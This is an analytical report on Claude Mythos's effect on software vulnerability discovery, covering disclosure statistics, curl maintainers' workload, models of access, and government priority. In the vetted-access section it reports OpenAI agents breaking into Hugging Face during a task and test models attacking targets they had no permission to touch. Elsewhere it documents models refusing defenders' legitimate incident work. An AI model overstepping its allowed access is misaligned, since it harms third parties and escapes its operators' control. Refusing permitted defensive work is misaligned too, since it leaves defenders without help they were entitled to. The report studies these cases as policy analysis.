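| NSA | By 19 April | Two anonymous sources, Axios |
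| About 150 more organisations, some in healthcare | From 2 June, after meeting security requirements | Announcement by Anthropic |
| General public | Early June, in the limited form of Fable 5 | Finley |
| CISA | About the second week of June | Two anonymous sources, Defense One |

The claim fits when the defender is CISA or a hospital, but not when it is a big software maker. The NSA, which spies, had Mythos about two months before CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure, and the NSA was probably preparing to use the model for attack by the time CISA could run it. Apple, Google and Microsoft had Mythos from the launch or earlier. Nothing suggests that the NSA had it before they did, although nobody has published the date the NSA started using it.

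Criminals mostly got these tools later. Apart from the people who got in through the contractor, no criminals are known to have had Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it. When anyone could buy or download a model, attackers and defenders got access at the same time, and whoever used it first had the advantage.

Getting the tool first also helps a defender less than an attacker, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, while defenders still have to install a patch. Suppose the makers of the patient-records system had started searching two months before criminals had a comparable model, and had shipped a patch on the first day. A hospital that took 87 days to install it, the time Moody's found typical for exploited flaws, would still be exposed for almost four weeks after the criminals got their model.

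All of this concerns one American company's model, Anthropic's Mythos. A Chinese or Russian intelligence agency could have had a comparable tool in 2025 without outsiders knowing. The access dates also depended heavily on Anthropic, which had the model first and decided who else could use it. If it had sold Mythos only to intelligence agencies in April, this would have been a clear example of attackers getting a tool first.

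## What early access to Claude Mythos did for defenders

The companies that got Claude Mythos first later published far more flaws in their own products, but nobody has shown that they suffered fewer attacks. The best evidence on both points is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. It covers all 176,384 flaws added to the CVE catalogue from January 2024 to October 2026.

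### Firms with the model and firms without it

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Without a comparison group, a count before and after the launch would overstate Mythos's effect, because AI searches were raising the number of published flaws almost everywhere in 2026. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could get Mythos.

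Mosk measured how fast each group's monthly count of published flaws grew, then subtracted the Chinese firms' growth from the Glasswing firms' growth. The calculation uses logarithms, so that a rise from 10 flaws to 20 counts about the same as a rise from 100 to 200. The difference came to 0.784, and

e^0.784 ≈ 2.2

The Glasswing firms therefore published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their monthly counts had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. For example, if a typical Chinese firm went from 10 flaws a month to 11, a Glasswing firm that started at 30 would publish 33 without the model and about 72 with it. The average Glasswing firm published 29 a month before the launch, and Mosk estimates the gain at about 36 a month.

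The factor of 2.2 describes a typical firm, because the method gives CrowdStrike, which publishes almost no flaws, as much weight as Microsoft. A version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws produces a factor of about 3.1. Mosk's monthly averages for individual firms show how uneven the rise was:

| Firm | Jan 2024 to Mar 2026 | Apr and May 2026 | Jun to Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
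| Google | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Huawei (barred) | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

The increase was largest for flaws with above-average capacity for damage, which rose to about 2.5 times the expected number. Flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a password roughly doubled, as did mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. So the firms were finding more than the crashes that fuzzers look for.

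Most of the extra flaws were probably new discoveries, not old ones the firms already knew about. If the firms had been clearing a backlog, many of the new entries would have had CVE numbers reserved long before publication. Instead, the typical wait between reserving a number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months hardly changed.

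### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. This increase is the most direct sign that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the overall rise. Reports from outsiders tripled, which accounts for about two fifths of the rise, although independent researchers had no access to Mythos. They could use other AI models, and many evidently did.

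Anthropic also chose the firms, which included some of the world's largest software makers, and these might have adopted AI tools early anyway. Mosk checked for this by treating the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. Some of the measured effect may also come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from February, the factor for Mythos fell from 2.2 to about 1.6. That may be too low, because many partners were already using Mythos in March and the calculation attributes that month's effect to the older model.

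A second comparison used 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. It stops in May 2026 because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The factor was only about 1.4, with a margin of error running from no effect to a doubling. One reason it was so low is that these firms could buy other American models. Another is that the comparison covers just two months of access, and the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller at first. Some of the 26 firms may also have already had Mythos. Anthropic said in its May update that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If Oracle was already using the model, the comparison understates how useful Mythos was.

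The factor of 2.2 compares firms that had Mythos with firms that had no Anthropic models and mostly had weaker Chinese ones. The factor of 1.4 is closer to what a Western software maker would gain from Mythos over the tools it can already buy, but it is much less certain.

China's disclosure rules could also distort the result. If the authorities had started holding back flaws in April 2026, Chinese firms would have published fewer and the gap would have widened even without Mythos. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. Flaws that never reached a public database wouldn't appear in this data, though. Another limitation is that five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the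 Chinese group's flaws. Limiting the group to 27 named technology firms lowered the factor to about 1.9. Mosk also added Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but they had published only 10 flaws in the whole period and made no difference.

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) separately confirms the timing. It counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The count covers 21 organisations, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Epoch AI's figures show that large organisations published many more serious flaws, but not which model found them, because there was no comparison group and OpenAI was running a similar programme called Daybreak.

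### Repairs kept pace, at least for published flaws

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk checked whether software makers took longer to fix flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, because it records the dates of both the report and the fix. The Glasswing firms did not become slower than other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

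These measurements leave out flaws that are still waiting for a fix. Glasswing's partners said they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month across all 13 firms. Some of the difference comes from partners outside the 13, and some flaws may never need a public entry. But these companies could also have many unfixed flaws that outsiders can't see.

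The study also follows flaws only as far as the software maker's fix, so it can't show whether the 200 hospitals installed anything. Microsoft published about six times as many flaws a month over the summer as it used to. One monthly update can fix hundreds of flaws, so a hospital doesn't have six times as much work, but each update changes more code and gives the technicians more to test. If they wait longer to install updates because of this, the hospital loses some of the benefit.

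### A smaller share of flaws attacked, but the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in zero-days, which are flaws already under attack when the firms published them.

This sounds like protection, but a share can also fall because the total has grown. Imagine a firm that publishes 1,000 flaws, 14 of which attackers exploit:

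| | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| The firm fixes nine of the 14 before attackers find them | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| The firm finds 1,800 more that attackers weren't using | 2,800 | 14 | 0.5% |

The firm's customers suffer fewer attacks in the second row and as many as before in the third, but the share is the same in both.

To tell the two apart, Mosk counted the exploited flaws themselves. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The number did not change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms either. The larger total can explain nearly all of the drop. If a firm publishes 2.2 times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share goes from 1.4 percent to

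1.4 / 2.2 ≈ 0.6%

which is a fall of 0.8 points out of the 0.9. The share of zero-days falls almost automatically, too. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody noticed an attack, whereas a flaw that turns up in a scan is usually one that nobody is known to be using.

Mosk accepts this explanation in the body of the paper and calls the fall in the share suggestive. The abstract concludes more boldly that the model helped defenders "find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This is literally true of the extra flaws, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found them.

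Early access may have provided protection even though the number didn't change. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit would appear later. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction.

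The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for attacks. Evidence that a flaw in a Chinese product has been exploited typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, while for Glasswing firms it typically appears the same day. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the drop in the share of flaws exploited within one month was not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds.

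The results are more informative about the opposite worry, that publishing thousands of extra flaws would give attackers thousands of new ways to break in. Researchers published about two thirds more working exploits for the Glasswing firms' flaws, roughly matching the rise in disclosures. A widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be attacked as the old ones. Even so, Mosk found no increase in the number that attackers exploited in the first three months. Attackers may have limited time and pick only the most profitable flaws, in which case the extra ones did little harm, at least at first.

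### Established researchers moved to other code

Many independent researchers earn bounties by finding flaws in Windows or Chrome before Microsoft or Google does. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month.

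The 981 researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing firms' products each found, on average, only about one fewer flaw every two years. Their finds in those products had already been gradually declining during 2025, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with Mythos.

Mosk's explanation is that the firms found the flaws first with their own AI searches. But outside reports to the same firms tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Newcomers with AI tools may therefore also have beaten established researchers to some flaws. The established researchers' move to less famous software probably helps its makers. The company behind the patient-records system, for example, may now get reports from people who used to study Windows, though it will need staff to deal with those reports.

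### The firms left out

Chinese firms had their own AI models, but these were weaker. On ExploitBench, a US government test of how well a model builds working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. GLM-5.2, one of the two most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed like American ones released four to seven months earlier.

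Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. The restriction also affects people outside China, because many countries use Chinese routers, cameras and laptops. Attackers exploit flaws in Chinese products about as often as flaws in most other firms' products, and many of the products they hack are routers and cameras that criminals add to large networks of hijacked devices. An American hospital with Windows computers and a Chinese-made router, for example, got the benefit of Mythos only for the computers.

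### What Anthropic's 129,000 flaws include

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is a much larger number than any in Mosk's data. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were high or critical severity. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) gave the total as more than 100,000.

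The 129,000 flaws outnumber those added to the CVE catalogue in 2026 up to mid-November. The 13 firms in Mosk's study published roughly 9,000 flaws between April and September, including those found by outsiders. So most of the 129,000 have never appeared in public. Companies may have quietly fixed many of them in their own systems, and others may still be unpatched. KIberblick points out that the partners' repairs to their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

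The figure also counts all the flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. It is good evidence that the partners searched very hard, but little evidence of how much safer their customers are.

### The curl test

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, published the best-known sceptical account of Mythos, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He says he signed a contract for access but never received it. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results. Of the five "confirmed" findings, one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The report also explained about twenty bugs clearly, with few false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools and called the hype "primarily marketing".

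But curl was an unusually hard test. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, so the easier mistakes were already gone when Mythos searched the code. A fair comparison would give every model the same earlier version of curl, which nobody did here.

Later discoveries suggest that the scan missed a good deal, though some of the flaws may be in code that developers wrote after May. By mid-October curl had published about 50 more vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 of them in a single release, including one of high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the security company AISLE found six of this year's curl vulnerabilities with its own AI system.

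Stenberg's complaint was about Mythos specifically. He considers AI tools far better at finding flaws than older automatic tools, and warns that a project that doesn't use AI tools leaves its flaws for attackers to find.

### Why large firms keep up and volunteers don't

A company like Microsoft can decide how much of its own code to scan each week and scan less if its engineers fall behind on repairs. It pays those engineers and can add more. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

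Volunteer maintainers can't control the flow of reports this way, because anyone with an AI model can scan their code and send them the results. curl's maintainers received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. By 2026 these reports were mostly accurate. That made them harder to handle than the previous year's invented ones, because the team could no longer dismiss them quickly.

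In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could recover. They felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features. Curl runs on billions of devices, and Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no worried companies bought a support contract.

In November, after curl asked to join Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, the scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers eventually accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. VulnCheck's count of rejected reports was taken partway through the maintainers' assessment.

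If each report took three hours to assess, one person would need 135 hours, or more than three working weeks, to get through all 45 and find five minor vulnerabilities. The maintainers also had 41 real problems to repair. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg described the episode, and he was thinking of leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

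The same difference may appear in Mosk's figures. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, was the only launch partner of its kind, and its count of published flaws barely rose while Google's rose more than ninefold. The foundation's total is far too small to include the Linux kernel, the largest open-source project. The small rise could mean that the foundation's other projects had fewer flaws to find, or fewer people to confirm and fix them.

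## Who should be allowed to use the strongest tools

A hospital can benefit from an AI model that finds software flaws even if it never uses the model. If Microsoft runs the model on Windows and fixes the flaws it finds, the hospital only has to install the patch. Access to the model is therefore separate from access to its findings.

Some products keep the two apart. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, can run on Mythos, but customers see only results such as a flaw or a suggested patch, and the model refuses to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. A developer that wants to let people use the model more freely has four main options:

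- a head start, in which a few large software makers get the model before anyone else
- vetted access, in which many defenders can apply and the developer checks who they are
- general release with safeguards, in which anyone can use the model but the developer blocks dangerous requests
- open weights, in which anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers

A developer can combine public access with restricted access. Anthropic sells one model under two names: Fable 5.2, which has safeguards and is for the public, and Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted users.

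### A head start for a few software makers

A few companies write much of the software that everyone else runs, and only they can repair it properly. Giving them the model first should therefore protect the most people for each organisation given access. It's also easier to watch 50 organisations than 5,000. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it argued that defenders had to start early because similar abilities would soon reach people who might not use them safely.

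The length of the head start depends on who is catching up. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI offered verified users its own specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Glasswing began. Criminals are more likely to rely on models they can download, many of them Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones.

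That may not be long enough. Suppose a software maker takes 30 days to search its code and check the results, then two weeks to write a patch. Moody's found that organisations typically take 107 days to install a patch for a flaw that attackers aren't yet using. The total is

30 + 14 + 107 = 151 days

A seven-month lead would leave about two months to spare, but a four-month lead would fall about a month short. Half of all organisations take longer than the median of 107 days.

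Developers can renew defenders' lead by giving them each new model first. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google did this in September with Gemini 4 Argon. By the time criminals have something like the first Mythos, Microsoft may have a model that finds harder flaws. But a hospital that is still installing the previous round of patches gains little from the next one.

A head start for chosen organisations leaves out everyone else, including most companies that make software for hospitals. CX Today reported that banks in the UK and elsewhere were frustrated that they couldn't get Mythos, while Japanese banks got it in June, after Japan's finance minister had set up a task force on the danger. Access may therefore depend partly on how hard a government pushes for it.

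The results so far are incomplete. Mosk found that the chosen firms published many more flaws, but did not find that they suffered fewer attacks. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Vetted access for many defenders

Vetting assumes that a developer can tell most defenders from most attackers. If it can, there is little reason to limit access to 50 organisations. OpenAI took this view in April, when Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to a small group.

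Anthropic moved towards the same position on 6 October 2026 by merging Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security workers fewer refusals on Anthropic's less powerful models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which now include Mythos.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
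| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious programs, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

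The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, so the first organisations to get Mythos continue to face the fewest restrictions. By default, Anthropic stores what users send and receive to look for misuse.

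OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general models without the filters that screen ordinary users' requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions for access, including identity checks, monitoring and legal promises about use. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. OpenAI lets approved individuals into Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic accepts only organisations for offensive work.

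OpenAI released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Riley reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first, with the rest to follow within weeks. Riley also reports that requests sent through the company's programming interface must normally come from approved networks. Defenders of critical infrastructure get their own Red group.

Vetting can fail because an approved user is dishonest or loses control of an account. Williams, the manager who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, would probably have passed any identity check. Suppose 1 in 1,000 approved organisations lets an attacker in. The chance that at least one of n organisations does so is

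1 − 0.999^n

which is about 5 percent for 50 organisations and over 99 percent for 5,000. A developer that vets thousands of defenders should therefore expect some attackers to get through, and should plan to catch them by monitoring. Tiers help, because a thief who steals a Defense Access account gets less than one who steals a Red Team account.

An honest user can also lose control of the model. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that surrounds a difficult task with easy targets the model has no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent, and with the instructions GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them. This is a large improvement, but real networks may contain kinds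 of easy targets that OpenAI didn't think of.

### General release with safeguards

The case for general release is that nobody can list all the people who need to defend software. The volunteer who wrote the scanning library may never apply for a vetted programme, but might well ask an ordinary chatbot to check the code. Anthropic's public models will review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. They block most other security work because the same skills help attackers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

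Dangerous requests and legitimate ones often look identical. A hospital technician and a criminal might both ask for a program that proves a flaw is real. If the tool's developer doesn't know who is asking, it has to help both or refuse both.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models in August. Models that Hugging Face was using over the internet, for example, refused to help with parts of an incident investigation. Refusals are particularly harmful during an investigation because the intruder may still be inside the system. The investigators have to work by hand, apply for access or find a model that will help.

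Company tests give some idea of how much safeguards block. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

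Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because OpenAI had also trained the general model to refuse such requests. So a defender who needs this kind of help gets little from Daybreak Blue. But the requests were chosen from the most sensitive kinds of work, so the table doesn't show how often defenders are refused in their everyday work.

Anthropic's results show a similar gap between tiers. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on all 50 test tasks for ordinary users, on 46 with Defense Access and on none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Many of the blocked tasks probably called for offensive work that Defense Access isn't meant to cover. Anthropic also admits that approved users may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

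Safeguards can also fail to stop attackers. The Chinese group that attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 used Claude Code, a product on general sale. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist attempts to talk it out of its rules, and to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. This provides some of the benefit of vetting without an application form, but a criminal who opens a new account may look harmless for a while.

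### Open weights

With open weights, no company can refuse a defender's request or close the defender's account. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records and private code never leave the building. The US order in June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. With the government's approval, the company first restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A Canadian hospital that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

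The same independence protects criminals. Nobody can watch what they do with a downloaded model, take it back or stop them from training the refusals out of it. Open release also removes defenders' head start, so a software maker that started searching for flaws on release day would still need about 151 days to protect a typical customer.

Some researchers argued in 2026 that defenders must build offensive AI themselves, because restrictions don't stop determined attackers. The premise is largely true of governments. A Chinese or Russian intelligence agency can train its own model, steal one, or hire people who don't need one. But most hospitals are more worried about criminals who want a ransom, and many of those criminals use whatever is cheap and easy to get. Restrictions that delay them by six months are useful even if they don't delay a spy agency.

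The conclusion also does not require open weights. Defenders can use offensive AI to attack their own systems under vetted access, as Daybreak Red and Red Team Access allow. The argument works better against refusing all offensive work than for publishing the strongest model.

Open models will keep improving whatever Anthropic and OpenAI decide, but a leading developer can still choose whether to publish its newest model. Doing so removes the months in which defenders could have used it to search for vulnerabilities before attackers did. If models of similar strength are already available, publishing a year-old one gives attackers very little and may help defenders who can't get approval to use restricted models.

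### A small hospital software maker under each arrangement

Take the company that sells the patient-records system to 200 hospitals. Suppose it has 15 employees, one of whom handles security part-time.

Under a head start, the company gets no direct benefit. Its customers' Windows computers become safer because Microsoft searches Windows for flaws, and someone may scan the volunteer's library. But nobody outside the company can search its private source code, so its own mistakes remain until it or an attacker finds them. The company would have to wait for the developer to widen access, and its 200 hospitals may be too few to give it priority.

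Vetted access suits the company better. It can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access if it uses two-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need stronger, phishing-resistant authentication and short-lived credentials. With Defense Access, the company can search its own code for flaws and check those it finds.

The price of the model is no longer the main obstacle. Suppose a thorough search reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the search costs

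100 × $8 + 5 × $40 = $1,000

The search would have cost $3,125 at the first Mythos's prices. If it turns up 40 possible flaws and each takes three hours to check, at $100 an hour, the checking costs $12,000. Credits for using the model, such as the $1 billion OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders, don't pay for those hours.

A small company that wants a realistic attack on its system will struggle to get Red Team Access. An in-house team must name its leader, show evidence of its skill and prove that the organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. Hiring a testing firm would be easier, and would let the company benefit from the strongest tool without using it. The firm can meet the evidence requirement with a recent CVE credit in its own name, but it also needs Anthropic's approval to work for customers,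 and may give the company only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Under general release, the company can start the same afternoon. A public model can point out a missing length check and suggest a repair, but it will probably refuse to prove that an attacker could exploit the mistake. The part-time security worker then has to decide from the explanation alone whether to delay other work to make the repair. Proof would help a great deal if the repair might stop old records from opening, but it hardly matters for a simple mistake, because adding the check takes less time than debating whether it is needed.

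With open weights, the company's own staff could adjust the model to do whatever they need. But the company would also have to rent or buy computers, set the model up and keep it running, which is a lot of work for one part-time worker. Criminals would have the model too, and could try it on the 200 installed systems while the company was still setting it up.

For this company, the best option looks like vetted access combined with a head start for the larger firms whose software it depends on. This works only if approval takes only days and the company can pay someone to check the results.

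### Who should decide

Schneier and co-authors have objected that one company should not decide alone who gets such a model. Anthropic's choices affected hospitals and banks worldwide that had no say in them. A company may also favour its customers, investors or home country without intending to. Anthropic suggested in April that "an independent, third-party body" might eventually take over large security projects of this kind.

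Anthropic had a better case for deciding alone who got access at first than it did later. Somebody had to decide quickly, only Anthropic knew what the model could do, and a committee of governments might have spent the whole head start choosing its members. But by October, Anthropic had had six months to find outsiders who could set the rules or hear appeals. Its published tiers improve on private invitations because they tell applicants what they need to show. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic is still the only place they can apply.

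The US government now helps review Specialized Access, and in June it approved which organisations got Mythos 5 back. But it isn't a neutral judge either, and foreign hospitals have no reason to expect equal treatment from it. An independent body could include software makers, hospitals and several governments, publish its criteria, and leave technical monitoring to the developer.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed matching the restrictions to the danger. Developers would promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access by default to the most dangerous, while giving defenders priority throughout. This fits the evidence better than a single rule for a whole model, because reviewing code and attacking a power grid are different activities, even if the same model does both. But a developer has to sort abilities into groups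 before it knows how people will combine them.

### Whether the NSA should go first

The NSA could use an early copy of a model for spying or for defence, and in 2026 it had Mythos about two months before CISA did. An Anthropic official said in April that the company would keep talking with the government because agencies play a critical role in both cyber defence and offence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic unveils new cybersecurity effort amid Iranian digital threat*.

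The best reason to let the NSA go first is that it protects classified networks, which no software company can search for it. Its experts might also notice dangers in a new model that the developer missed, but a developer can get expert testing without involving a spy agency. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluate models and don't run spying operations.

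Early access also gives the NSA an advantage that exists only because software makers have to wait. Suppose the agency gets a model 30 days before the makers do and finds 40 flaws that they would have found with the same model. It can use those flaws until the makers find them and users install the patches. The VEP's board may order some of the flaws disclosed, but if the makers had received the model on the same day as the NSA, they could have begun repairs a month earlier without any order. An executive order signed in June could create such a gap. Otto reported that it set up a voluntary system in which developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before public release. Developers could avoid the problem by giving software makers the model during the review.

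Making the NSA wait until civilian defenders have finished fixing vulnerabilities would go too far the other way, because that work never ends and foreign spies would not wait. The agency's own defenders would also have weaker tools than the companies that supply it.

Giving both groups access on the same day avoids most of these problems, provided that "both groups" includes CISA. Including a civilian agency early is clearly feasible. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among those given Mythos around the start of June. If so, ENISA got the model slightly before CISA, its American counterpart.

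Simultaneous access would not stop the NSA from using the model to attack, so the developer would have to limit that use separately. Anthropic's rules already require a government team applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the target system has approved each test in advance. The NSA can meet that condition for American military networks but not for a foreign ministry's, so any offensive work there would need separate terms. Anthropic could delay those terms until software makers have had the model for several months, while letting the NSA's defenders use it from the first day.

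## Who should be told about the flaws that AI finds

If an AI model finds the missing length check in the scanning library, somebody has to tell the volunteer, who can fix it. The firewall companies that protect the hospitals could also use the information before the patch is ready. But anyone who hears about the flaw early might leak it, and some might exploit it.

Some invented figures show who is worth telling. Suppose the patch is 30 days away, and criminals have a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves in that time. On average, 10 of the 200 hospitals would be open to attack. A firewall company could block the malicious scans at 120 hospitals, but has a 1 percent chance of leaking the flaw. Telling it raises the criminals' chance of getting the flaw to about 6 percent and leaves only 80 hospitals unprotected:

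0.06 × 80 ≈ 5

If the volunteer instead tells an organisation that is just as likely to leak and can't protect any hospital, the average rises from 10 to 12.

Keeping vulnerability reports secret may matter less than it used to. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers no longer need to read a report when they can ask their own AI model. He is probably right about easy flaws, which many people find at the same time. But he also says the hard part is now working out which findings are real, and that attackers probably have the same difficulty. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would save them that work, so it is still well worth stealing.

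AI developers already hold such lists, including Anthropic's backlog of reported flaws with no known patch.

### Three routes to a fix

The most direct option is to tell whoever maintains the software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers such reports to companies and open-source maintainers. Few people learn of the flaw, and one of them can repair it. But the maintainers may be short of time. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers, one of whom reads each report and tries to reproduce the fault before the team gives a verdict. The volunteer in the example also has no list of the products that contain the library, so they can't warn the makers.

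A civilian coordinator such as CERT/CC can look for the makers of other affected products, pass on the report and get them to publish on the same day. It is most useful when a flaw affects many products or a maintainer doesn't answer. The drawback is that more people who can't repair the software themselves have a copy of the report, and the report may have to wait in another queue.

The report can also go to a body that includes an intelligence agency. Such an agency may know that foreign hackers are already using the flaw, in which case the volunteer would know to fix it before anything else. But the agency may also want to use the flaw itself. China's reporting rule creates this conflict by law, because companies' reports can reach the country's spy service. The United States set up a voluntary body in 2026, and the NSA takes part in it.

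### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

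- to coordinate scanning, so that participants don't all search the same software
- to discover flaws and check that they are real
- to decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches

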